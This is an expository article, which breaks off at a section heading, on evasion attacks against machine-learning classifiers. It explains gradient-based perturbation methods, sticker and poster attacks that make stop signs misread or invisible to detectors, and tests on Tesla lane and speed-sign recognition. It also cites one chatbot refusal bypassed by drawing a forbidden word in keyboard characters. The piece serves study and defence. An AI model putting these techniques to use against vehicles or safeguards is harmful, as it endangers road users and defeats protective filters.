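# Evasion Attacks on Deployed Machine-Learning Classifiers: Road Signs, Malware, Language-Model Guardrails and Code Assistants

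## What an evasion attack is and why classifiers are open to it

An evasion attack is a change to the input of a trained machine-learning system that makes the system give the answer an attacker wants. The changed input still serves its original purpose. Drivers still read the altered sign as a stop sign, the altered program still runs, and the reworded chatbot request keeps its meaning. Researchers have demonstrated evasion against road-sign recognition, antivirus software, filters that screen chatbot inputs and outputs, and assistants that write code. Spammers used a crude version more than twenty years ago.

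These systems differ widely, but most contain a classifier, and much of their vulnerability to evasion comes from how the classifier turns an input into a decision.

### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category. It might label an email spam or legitimate, a file malicious or harmless, or a road sign as one of several dozen types. It computes a score from features, which are measurements of the input such as the brightness of each pixel or the number of times a word occurs, and compares the score with a threshold to choose the category. For example, a malware detector computes a score $g(x)$ for a file $x$ and labels the file malicious if $g(x)$ is zero or more and harmless if it is below zero. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, a surface that splits the space of possible inputs in two. A model with many categories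 computes a score for each and outputs the top-scoring category, so a boundary lies wherever two categories tie for the highest score.

Training adjusts the classifier's score until it separates the examples in the training data. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) points out that the score is relatively unconstrained in regions without training data, because training barely penalizes errors there. Ordinary inputs rarely fall in these regions, but an attacker can deliberately alter an input so that it does.

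Most files on most computers are harmless, so even a low rate of false positives (harmless inputs that the classifier flags) would interrupt many users. Makers of malware classifiers therefore often set the threshold conservatively, as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. This makes evasion somewhat easier, because a malicious file can still look suspicious and pass, as long as it stays below the threshold.

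### Evasion and poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by when in the model's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts what the model learns by controlling some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker can alter only the inputs. An altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation.

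NIST classes evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces predictions that serve the attacker's objective. Its other two classes of harm are availability breakdowns, which stop people from using the system, and privacy compromises, which leak its training data or internals. Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input, so the attack requires control of both. Pure evasion requires control of only the input, so anyone who can send an email, upload a file or type a prompt can attempt it, even against a system whose training data is clean.

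### The attacker's problem

Biggio and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Starting from an input $x$ that the classifier would catch, the attacker looks for a changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the changed input is from the original, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance the attacker can allow. The formula minimizes the score, although any score below the threshold would do. If the score were only just below the threshold, the classifier's maker could defeat the attack by lowering the threshold slightly.

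Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the problem round. They fixed the wrong answer $l$ that they wanted from an image classifier $f$ and searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produced it:

$$\min_{r} \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the range that an image can hold.

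In both versions, the limit on distance substitutes for the requirement that the input keep its function, which is harder to specify. For an image, closeness is a fair substitute because a person who cannot see the difference will still recognise the object. A perturbation on a real sign also has to keep working as the viewing distance, angle and light change.

A modified program must still run and do what its author intended. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it will, because altering one byte can break a program, while adding a large block of material may not affect what it does. Biggio and colleagues faced this problem with PDF files, which commonly carry malware. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attack only to increase the counts of the file's structural keywords. The extra constraint is $x \le x'$ for every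 feature.

An attacker who alters a prompt must preserve its meaning. Text is also discrete, so the attacker cannot move a word a hundredth of the way towards another word. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refused the request when the word was written in plain English but answered it when the word was drawn.

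Methods built for images therefore do not carry over directly. Vassilev and colleagues report that in network security such methods produced infeasible examples, with feature values that no working network traffic could have. The attacker has to find feature values that evade the classifier and then find a real object that has them.

### Many small changes add up

The simplest classifier scores an input with a weighted sum of its features, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ contains one weight for each feature and $b$ is a constant. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, converts the score into a probability.

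Take an invented classifier with 10,000 features whose weights have a mean absolute size of 0.05. Some input scores −2, which gives the category in question a probability of about 0.12. The attacker now moves every feature by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. Each move raises the score, on average by $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$. Ten thousand of them raise it by 5. The score goes from −2 to +3 and the probability from about 0.12 to about 0.95, although no feature has moved by more than 0.01. (An attacker who wants a lower score reverses all the signs.)

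Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because the increases and decreases in the score mostly cancel. If every weight in the example had a size of exactly 0.05, random signs would typically shift the score by about $0.0005 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$, a hundredth of the shift from the directed change. So a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still be open to attack. Szegedy and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but directed perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

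The arithmetic in the example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With $n$ features, a mean absolute weight $m$ and a largest permitted change $\varepsilon$ per feature, the score can move by $\varepsilon m n$. This amount grows with the number of features even though $\varepsilon$ stays the same, and a photograph has many features because it has many pixels.

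A neural network does not compute a plain weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating it as if it did in the neighbourhood of a given input. The gradient, which records how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, then takes the place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method computes the perturbation in a single step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

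$J$ is the loss function, $\theta$ is the set of network parameters, $x$ is the image and $y$ is its correct label. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, whereas the attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to increase it.

Their illustration became the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which people cannot see. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that the change affects the 32-bit numbers that enter the network but is too small to alter the picture's 8-bit representation. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary 8-bit image file would therefore undo the attack. The picture demonstrates a property of the network rather than a usable attack on a deployed system.

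The method also worked on handwritten digits. With a larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which still left the digits legible, it made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same type of network misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam filters were the first classifiers to face evasion attacks. A filter that learns from past mail gives positive weight to words common in spam and negative weight to words common in legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues describe how spammers responded by disguising the spam words and inserting legitimate ones. Both tricks lower the message's weighted sum, but the spammer has to keep the advertisement readable. Vassilev and colleagues trace the research back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and credit Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and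 Meek (2005) with demonstrating adversarial examples against the linear classifiers used in spam filters.

In 2013 two groups independently extended the idea to more complex models by following gradients. Biggio and colleagues tried it on classifiers of PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, then counted how many malicious files got through as the attacker added keywords. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file got past a linear detector. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because their scores were nearly flat over large regions and gave the attack no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack's formula that pulled each file towards the features of known legitimate documents, many more malicious files got past the networks.

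Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in their work on image classifiers, including the large networks that had recently transformed the field. For every network and image they tried, they found a visually similar image that the network misclassified. This drew far more attention than the spam work had, because spam filters were simple models that spammers were known to attack, whereas these networks scored extremely well on ordinary tests and nobody had expected a barely visible change to alter their answers.

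### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The example above assumed that the attacker had the weights. This is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers have this much access, but testers assume it to measure how a system performs in the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the system's answers. Gray-box settings fall between the two. For example, an attacker might know which features a malware detector measures but not how it weighs them.

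Hiding the model's internals gives limited protection, because an attacker can work from its outputs. If the system reveals its scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it reveals only the final category, the attacker can start from an input on the wrong side of the decision boundary and move it towards the original, checking at each step that the answer stays wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to a service that answers anyone, but harder to send to one that limits or monitors requests.

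An attacker may also need very few queries, or none, because an adversarial example made on one model often works on another, a property called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and sends the result to the real target. Biggio and colleagues simulated this by training a substitute on 100 PDF files, a fifth of the number used for the target, and labelling them by querying the target. The substitute's adversarial examples evaded the target only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge of the target.

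Transfer is unreliable, though. Szegedy and colleagues compared two similar small networks trained on handwritten digits. Examples made against the larger network caused the smaller one to err 20.3% of the time, but the rate was only 6.6% in the other direction. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the perturbations did transfer to some extent, but most failed on the second network.

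The attacker's goal also affects the odds of success. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that perturbations meant to cause any error transferred to other models more readily than perturbations meant to cause a particular one. Building each example against several models at once raised the success of both kinds. With road signs, making a classifier miss a stop sign is easier than making it report a specific speed limit. The distinction doesn't apply to a malware detector with two categories, because the only possible error on a malicious file is to label it benign, which is what the attacker wants.

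### Why the weakness exists

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are open to evasion because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier guessed that the networks' boundaries were so contorted that small pockets of error lay next to every correct answer. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but the networks then inherit the weakness of the weighted sum. A one-step method that assumes linearity would hardly work so well if the networks were not close to linear. Linearity would also explain why attacks transfer between models, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights and so are fooled by similar changes. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified the same altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the network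 and a classifier built from strongly non-linear units. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explained every error.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A network of this type is made of many linear pieces, and the linear account implies that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more pieces in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in a random direction. It treats this as a falsification of the linear account. The result rules out the strict version of the claim, but the one-step attack still works, because it only needs the gradient to point roughly the right way over a short distance.

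The linear account also leaves something out. It says that many small weights add up, without saying why a well-trained model should give weight to thousands of faint patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the patterns are useful. In their definitions a feature $f$ is a function that turns an input into a number, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each input:

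$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Training rewards a model for accuracy alone, so it will pick up both kinds. The definition also fits the spam filter. Words typical of legitimate mail really do predict legitimate mail, and a spammer can add them for nothing.

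Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph, they picked a category at random, perturbed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that category, and changed its label to match. To a person, many of the resulting photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. This shows that the perturbations contained patterns that also help classify real photographs, and were not just quirks of the first classifier.

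One objection is that the perturbations might have added faint traces of features people can see, such as a cat's outline. Gabriel Goh measured this effect in a published response and found it small. A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence against this objection, because the new label depended on the old one. Every dog, for example, was relabelled as a cat, so the visible content of the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong label. A classifier trained on these pictures still got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right.

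Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a model that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels). Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier that was substantially resistant to attack. At least part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data. This also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models that learn from similar data come to depend on similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that such features are the only cause, and they cite adversarial examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit them.

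More recent work examines how a network stores what it has learned. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one feature then disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments, on toy models and on a standard image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable, and that this mechanism complements the older explanations.

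*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to fragile features. Earlier experiments had found that adversarial training reduces superposition, and the paper proposes that this happens because the training makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack in. The researchers tested this on an artificial dataset in which they had decided beforehand which features were robust, and the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Real photographs come with no list of their features, so the explanation can't be checked on them in the same way. The finding still fits with a report by Vassilev and colleagues that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, since the features that an attacker can exploit also helped the classifier get ordinary cases right.

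## Stickers on a stop sign in the 2018 road-sign experiment

The altered panda that fooled GoogLeNet was a digital image, but someone who wants to fool a car's camera can change only the road sign, not the picture the camera takes of it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether an attack could work under that limit in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which they presented at a computer-vision conference in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier then classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of their lab photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video shot in a moving car. The classifier was a research model they had built and trained themselves, not the software of any car on sale.

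### Why a digital perturbation fails on a real sign

An ordinary digital attack computes its perturbation for one exact grid of pixels. A camera in an approaching car captures the sign at a new size and angle in each frame, so the perturbation falls on different pixels, and its fine detail disappears at a distance. Sunlight, shade and weather change the colours, and dirt can cover part of the sign or the lens.

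Printing also adds errors, because a printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show and does not reproduce even those exactly. A camera sensor might not register a change as faint as the one in the panda picture. An attacker working on real signs usually has to make changes that people can see, although Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes.

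The background also makes a physical attack harder. Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, including the background. An attacker in the street controls only the surface of the sign, and the background changes as the car moves.

Some perturbations survive printing. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, and a classifier still misread many of them. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that Kurakin's group took the photographs almost straight on, then warped and cropped each one back to the shape of the original image.

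### The method, term by term

Eykholt and colleagues call their method Robust Physical Perturbations. It starts from Szegedy and colleagues' problem, here with $\delta$ for the perturbation, $f_\theta$ for the classifier and $y^*$ for the chosen wrong label. The method turns the two requirements, a small change and the wrong label, into costs and minimizes their sum:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|\delta\|_p + J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y^*\big).$$

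The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second is the loss $J$, which is small when the classifier's output is close to $y^*$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much priority a faint change gets over a reliable one.

This version works for a single image $x$. The full formula adapts it to a real sign:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

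$M_x$ is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the classifier's input. Multiplying by it erases the perturbation wherever the grid is zero, which confines the change to the sign. The mask also sets the shape of the stickers, which the researchers made resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing it on signs and tend to ignore it. To decide where to put the stickers, they first computed a perturbation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was most vulnerable, and the researchers placed the mask there.

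NPS is the non-printability score, a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|.$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation and $P$ is the set of printable colours. For each colour in the perturbation, the formula multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds no penalty. A colour far from every printable one adds a large penalty.

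The last term accounts for changes in distance, angle and light. $X^V$ is a collection of images of the sign. Some are photographs the researchers took from different positions and in different light, and others are simulated variations with random cropping, brightness and distortion. The function $T_i$ transforms the perturbation to match the sign in image $i$, so if the sign appears rotated, the stickers rotate with it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of the loss over the collection.

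As an invented example, suppose that an attacker compares two patterns in five views, and that the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the target label. With the first pattern, that probability is 99% in the first view and 1% in the other four, so the average loss is about 3.7. With the second, it is 60% in all five views, so the average loss is about 0.5. An attack computed from the first view alone would choose the first pattern, but averaging favours the second, which makes the target the most probable label in every view.

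### Two classifiers and two kinds of test

Both classifiers take as input an image already cropped to the sign and resized. The first, LISA-CNN, is a small neural network trained on LISA, a dataset of US road signs. LISA covers 47 kinds of sign but has few examples of some, so the researchers used only the 17 most common. LISA-CNN labelled 91% of its test images correctly.

The second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The researchers had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with US ones from LISA. GTSRB-CNN correctly classified 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 photographs of stop signs.

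The attack was white-box. The researchers argued that a real attacker could build a close copy of a car's model by reverse-engineering the car, but they did not test this. They left black-box attacks as an open question.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the clean sign and the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and had classified the clean sign correctly from the same position. This kept the classifier's ordinary mistakes out of the count.

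For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph. They cropped the sign out of every tenth frame and classified it. Taking every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

| Classifier | Change to the sign | Target label | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
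| LISA-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Printed stop sign with a faint perturbation | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Printed right-turn sign with an altered arrow | Stop | 73.3% | – |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

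Each stationary rate is based on 15 photographs, so the 100% for the black and white stickers means 15 out of 15. In those photographs, LISA-CNN's confidence in the speed limit label ranged from 37% to 79%. The narrowest margin was at 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, where "stop" was only six percentage points behind. The graffiti-style stickers failed to produce the target label in five photographs, all taken from 10 feet or nearer. The attack on GTSRB-CNN failed to produce its target label in three of 15 photographs, of which one was classified as "keep right" and two as "stop".

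The researchers expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames before acting. Both sets of abstract stickers caused the classifier to misread the sign in most of the sampled drive-by frames, which would have been enough to decide such a vote.

The cropping inflated these rates. The researchers cropped each image by hand to match the clean photographs they had used to compute the perturbation. When they tested the abstract stickers with random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the rate for the target label averaged 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%, respectively. These matter more for safety, because a car that does not recognise a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label its classifier assigns.

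The method also worked on household objects and against Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier that the researchers had not trained. The classifier labelled a microwave oven with a sticker on it as a phone in 90% of photographs, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a cash machine in 71.4%.

### Eyeglass frames, a turtle and a toaster

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, had already attacked face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. For one test they trained a network on about 40 photographs each of 140 celebrities and three researchers, according to Eye on AI's *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?*. Boing Boing (2016) reported success rates of "up to 100%" and a cost of $0.22 a pair. The 100% figure is a best case, and Sharif and colleagues worked mainly with white-box systems.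 Their conditions were also easier than those on a road, because the camera was in front of the face and the distance and lighting hardly changed. Eykholt and colleagues took their non-printability score from this work.

Athalye and colleagues made the average over views into a general method, which they named Expectation Over Transformation. Starting from an original $x$, it looks for an altered version $x'$ that solves

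$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

Each $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of light, drawn from a set $T$ that the attacker chooses. The first average rewards confidence in the target label $y_t$. The second penalizes the visible difference between the altered and original versions, measured after the transformation because the classifier receives the transformed image.

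For a solid object, $x$ is the colour pattern on its surface and $t$ renders the object from a random viewpoint. The researchers included random colour errors among the transformations because colour 3D printing was inaccurate. The attack simulates every view, so it needs no photographs of the object. Eykholt and colleagues worried that simulation alone would miss some physical effects.

Athalye and colleagues photographed a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial pattern 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle, a target they had picked at random, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in two. The attack worked less often on a printed baseball, which the model labelled an espresso in 59% of photographs and a baseball in 10%. The model labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The perturbation generally had to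 be larger to work across a wider range of views.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, placed a printed sticker next to an object instead of altering the object itself. They designed the sticker to work on average across many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so it did not depend on any particular scene. In their demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An attacker could publish such a sticker online for anyone to print.

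Brown and colleagues believe the sticker works because an image classifier gives each picture only one label and so learns to detect the most prominent thing in it. They made the sticker more prominent to the network than any real object, and it worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. It worked less well on a phone app they had not designed it for, and only when it filled a large part of the image.

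### The objection that cars use detectors

If Brown and colleagues are right about the cause, an object detector should resist the sticker, because it searches a whole scene, draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box separately. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker was and still recognise everything else. A driving system needs a detector because its camera captures whole streets rather than cropped signs.

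Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that an altered sign would fool a detector only from a small range of distances, so an approaching car would read it correctly in most frames. They attacked the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detector with three standard digital methods, printed the altered signs on paper and photographed them. With one of the methods, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones from half a metre away. From a metre and a half, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers also drove towards larger printed signs with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread these signs, although in one run it identified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames.

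This was good evidence against standard digital attacks, but those attacks did not average over views. YOLO also missed most clean signs from a metre and a half, so the attack had few detections to suppress. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could make a perturbation that worked under most viewing conditions.

Eykholt and colleagues had designed their stickers to do that, so in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones.

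Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping, because cutting a sign out of each frame and resizing it to a standard size removes much of the variation in distance and angle that the stickers supposedly survived. A detector places its boxes less precisely, so an adversarial pattern has to keep working as its position within the box shifts. A detector also receives the sign's surroundings, and usually more detail than the 32 by 32 pixels that the Eykholt group's classifiers received. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

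The objection held for the original stickers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, repeats that signs with those stickers were not dangerous to detectors and adds that autonomous vehicles more often use detectors than classifiers.

### The reply on YOLO

By December 2017 both groups had attacked detectors successfully. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed a pattern from many frames of video, but they had to change the whole face of the sign drastically. Of their three printed designs, only the most heavily altered clearly worked. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real sign nearby. When they confined the changes to a small area, as stickers would, the attack mostly failed.

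They suggested that faint changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, as in the weighted sum, and so are easily disturbed. Heavy changes, they thought, still work when the view shifts because they form a pattern that the network recognises as something else.

The Eykholt group had more success with stickers. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported that YOLO detected their new stickered sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. They published the full results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

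Hiding a sign from a detector takes more than changing one label. The version they attacked, YOLO v2, divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and considers five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. If any one of them scores high enough as a stop sign, the detector reports a stop sign. The researchers therefore replaced the loss in their formula with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

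$$J_d = \max_{s,\,b} \; P(s, b, \text{stop sign}),$$

where $s$ is the cell and $b$ is the box. Once the highest probability is below the detection threshold, all the others are too.

They also placed and rotated the sign at random while computing new patterns, because their first ones stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. They replaced the penalty on the perturbation's size with one that favours smooth patterns, because pixelated patterns worked less well from a distance.

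The researchers filmed a stop sign covered by a full-size printed poster or marked with two rectangular stickers. Each recording began 30 feet away and ended when the sign left the camera's view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector failed to find the sign. The researchers computed the attack using only YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well it transfers to another detector.

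| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These results showed that a printed pattern can fool a detector across a range of views. Against YOLO v2, the attack worked in most frames even outdoors, so a majority vote across frames would have missed the sign. The attack transferred much less well to Faster R-CNN outdoors, where that detector still found the stickered sign in about four out of five frames.

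The experiment only partly answered the objection about distance. A car travelling at 20 mph covers 30 feet in about a second, so it would normally have to detect the sign from farther away than where these recordings began. The researchers also found that the attack failed when poor light, long distances or sharp angles hid the details of the pattern and left only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible.

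In a preliminary test, the researchers also made YOLO v2 detect stop signs that did not exist. When they put several copies of a different sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, it reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) later tested both attacks, hiding objects and making false ones appear, on the newer YOLO v3 and on Faster R-CNN.

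Eykholt and colleagues tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN, both publicly available research models, in isolation. In a car, a detector is one part of a control system, with other processing before and after it. The group said they did not know whether their attack would work against such a system. Other researchers later tried road-sign attacks on cars that were on sale.

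## Road-sign attacks tested on commercial cars

Carmakers keep the design of their sign-recognition systems secret, so an attacker has to rely on attacks that transfer from other models or on trial and error. Two security teams made Teslas behave incorrectly in 2019 and 2020. Researchers later tried three published attacks on cars from four makers, but 28 of the 30 combinations they tested had no effect.

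### Stickers on a road and tape on a sign

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane while the driver supervises. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that the team broke into the car's Autopilot computer. This access let the team feed altered pictures to the lane-recognition network and read the results, but the finished attacks on the road did not need it.

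The team first tried to stop the network from detecting a lane line. Slight changes to the image had little effect, but heavier ones made the network miss the line. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, although the team thought the patches were so conspicuous that any driver would notice them. The team suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

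A network that can recognize broken lane lines might also mistake other marks for lines. Three tiny squares drawn on a camera image made the network detect a lane with high confidence. The team then put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. With automatic steering on, the car followed the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team reported no success rate for this test.

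According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that the lane-recognition attack was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly praised the work. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had apparently patched the flaws. However, the fixes Tesla listed in its reply were for a separate break-in that let the team steer the car with a gamepad, and Tesla announced no change to lane recognition.

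In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee describes testing altered speed limit signs on a Tesla Model S and Model X from 2016, which had Mobileye cameras with the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier and put them on a 35 mph sign, which the Tesla's camera then read as 85 mph. They gradually removed stickers, and the car still displayed 85 when the only alteration left was a strip of black tape, about two inches long, on the 3.

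The misreading could affect the car's speed because its cruise control could adopt the limit the camera had read. This seemed to happen only if the driver double-tapped a lever when first switching on the cruise control. In the test, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before it reached 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* wrongly reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour"; 50 mph is the difference between the two speed limits.

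McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye did not consider the tape an attack, because a person could also misread the altered sign. If so, the sign does not meet the usual condition for an evasion attack, which is that people still read it correctly. McAfee countered that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Settling the disagreement would require testing how drivers read the sign from a moving car.

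A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera read the altered sign correctly, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. By then Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in new cars. McAfee's Steve Povolny told Fortune (2020) it was "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before cars became truly autonomous.

### Three attacks on four makes of car

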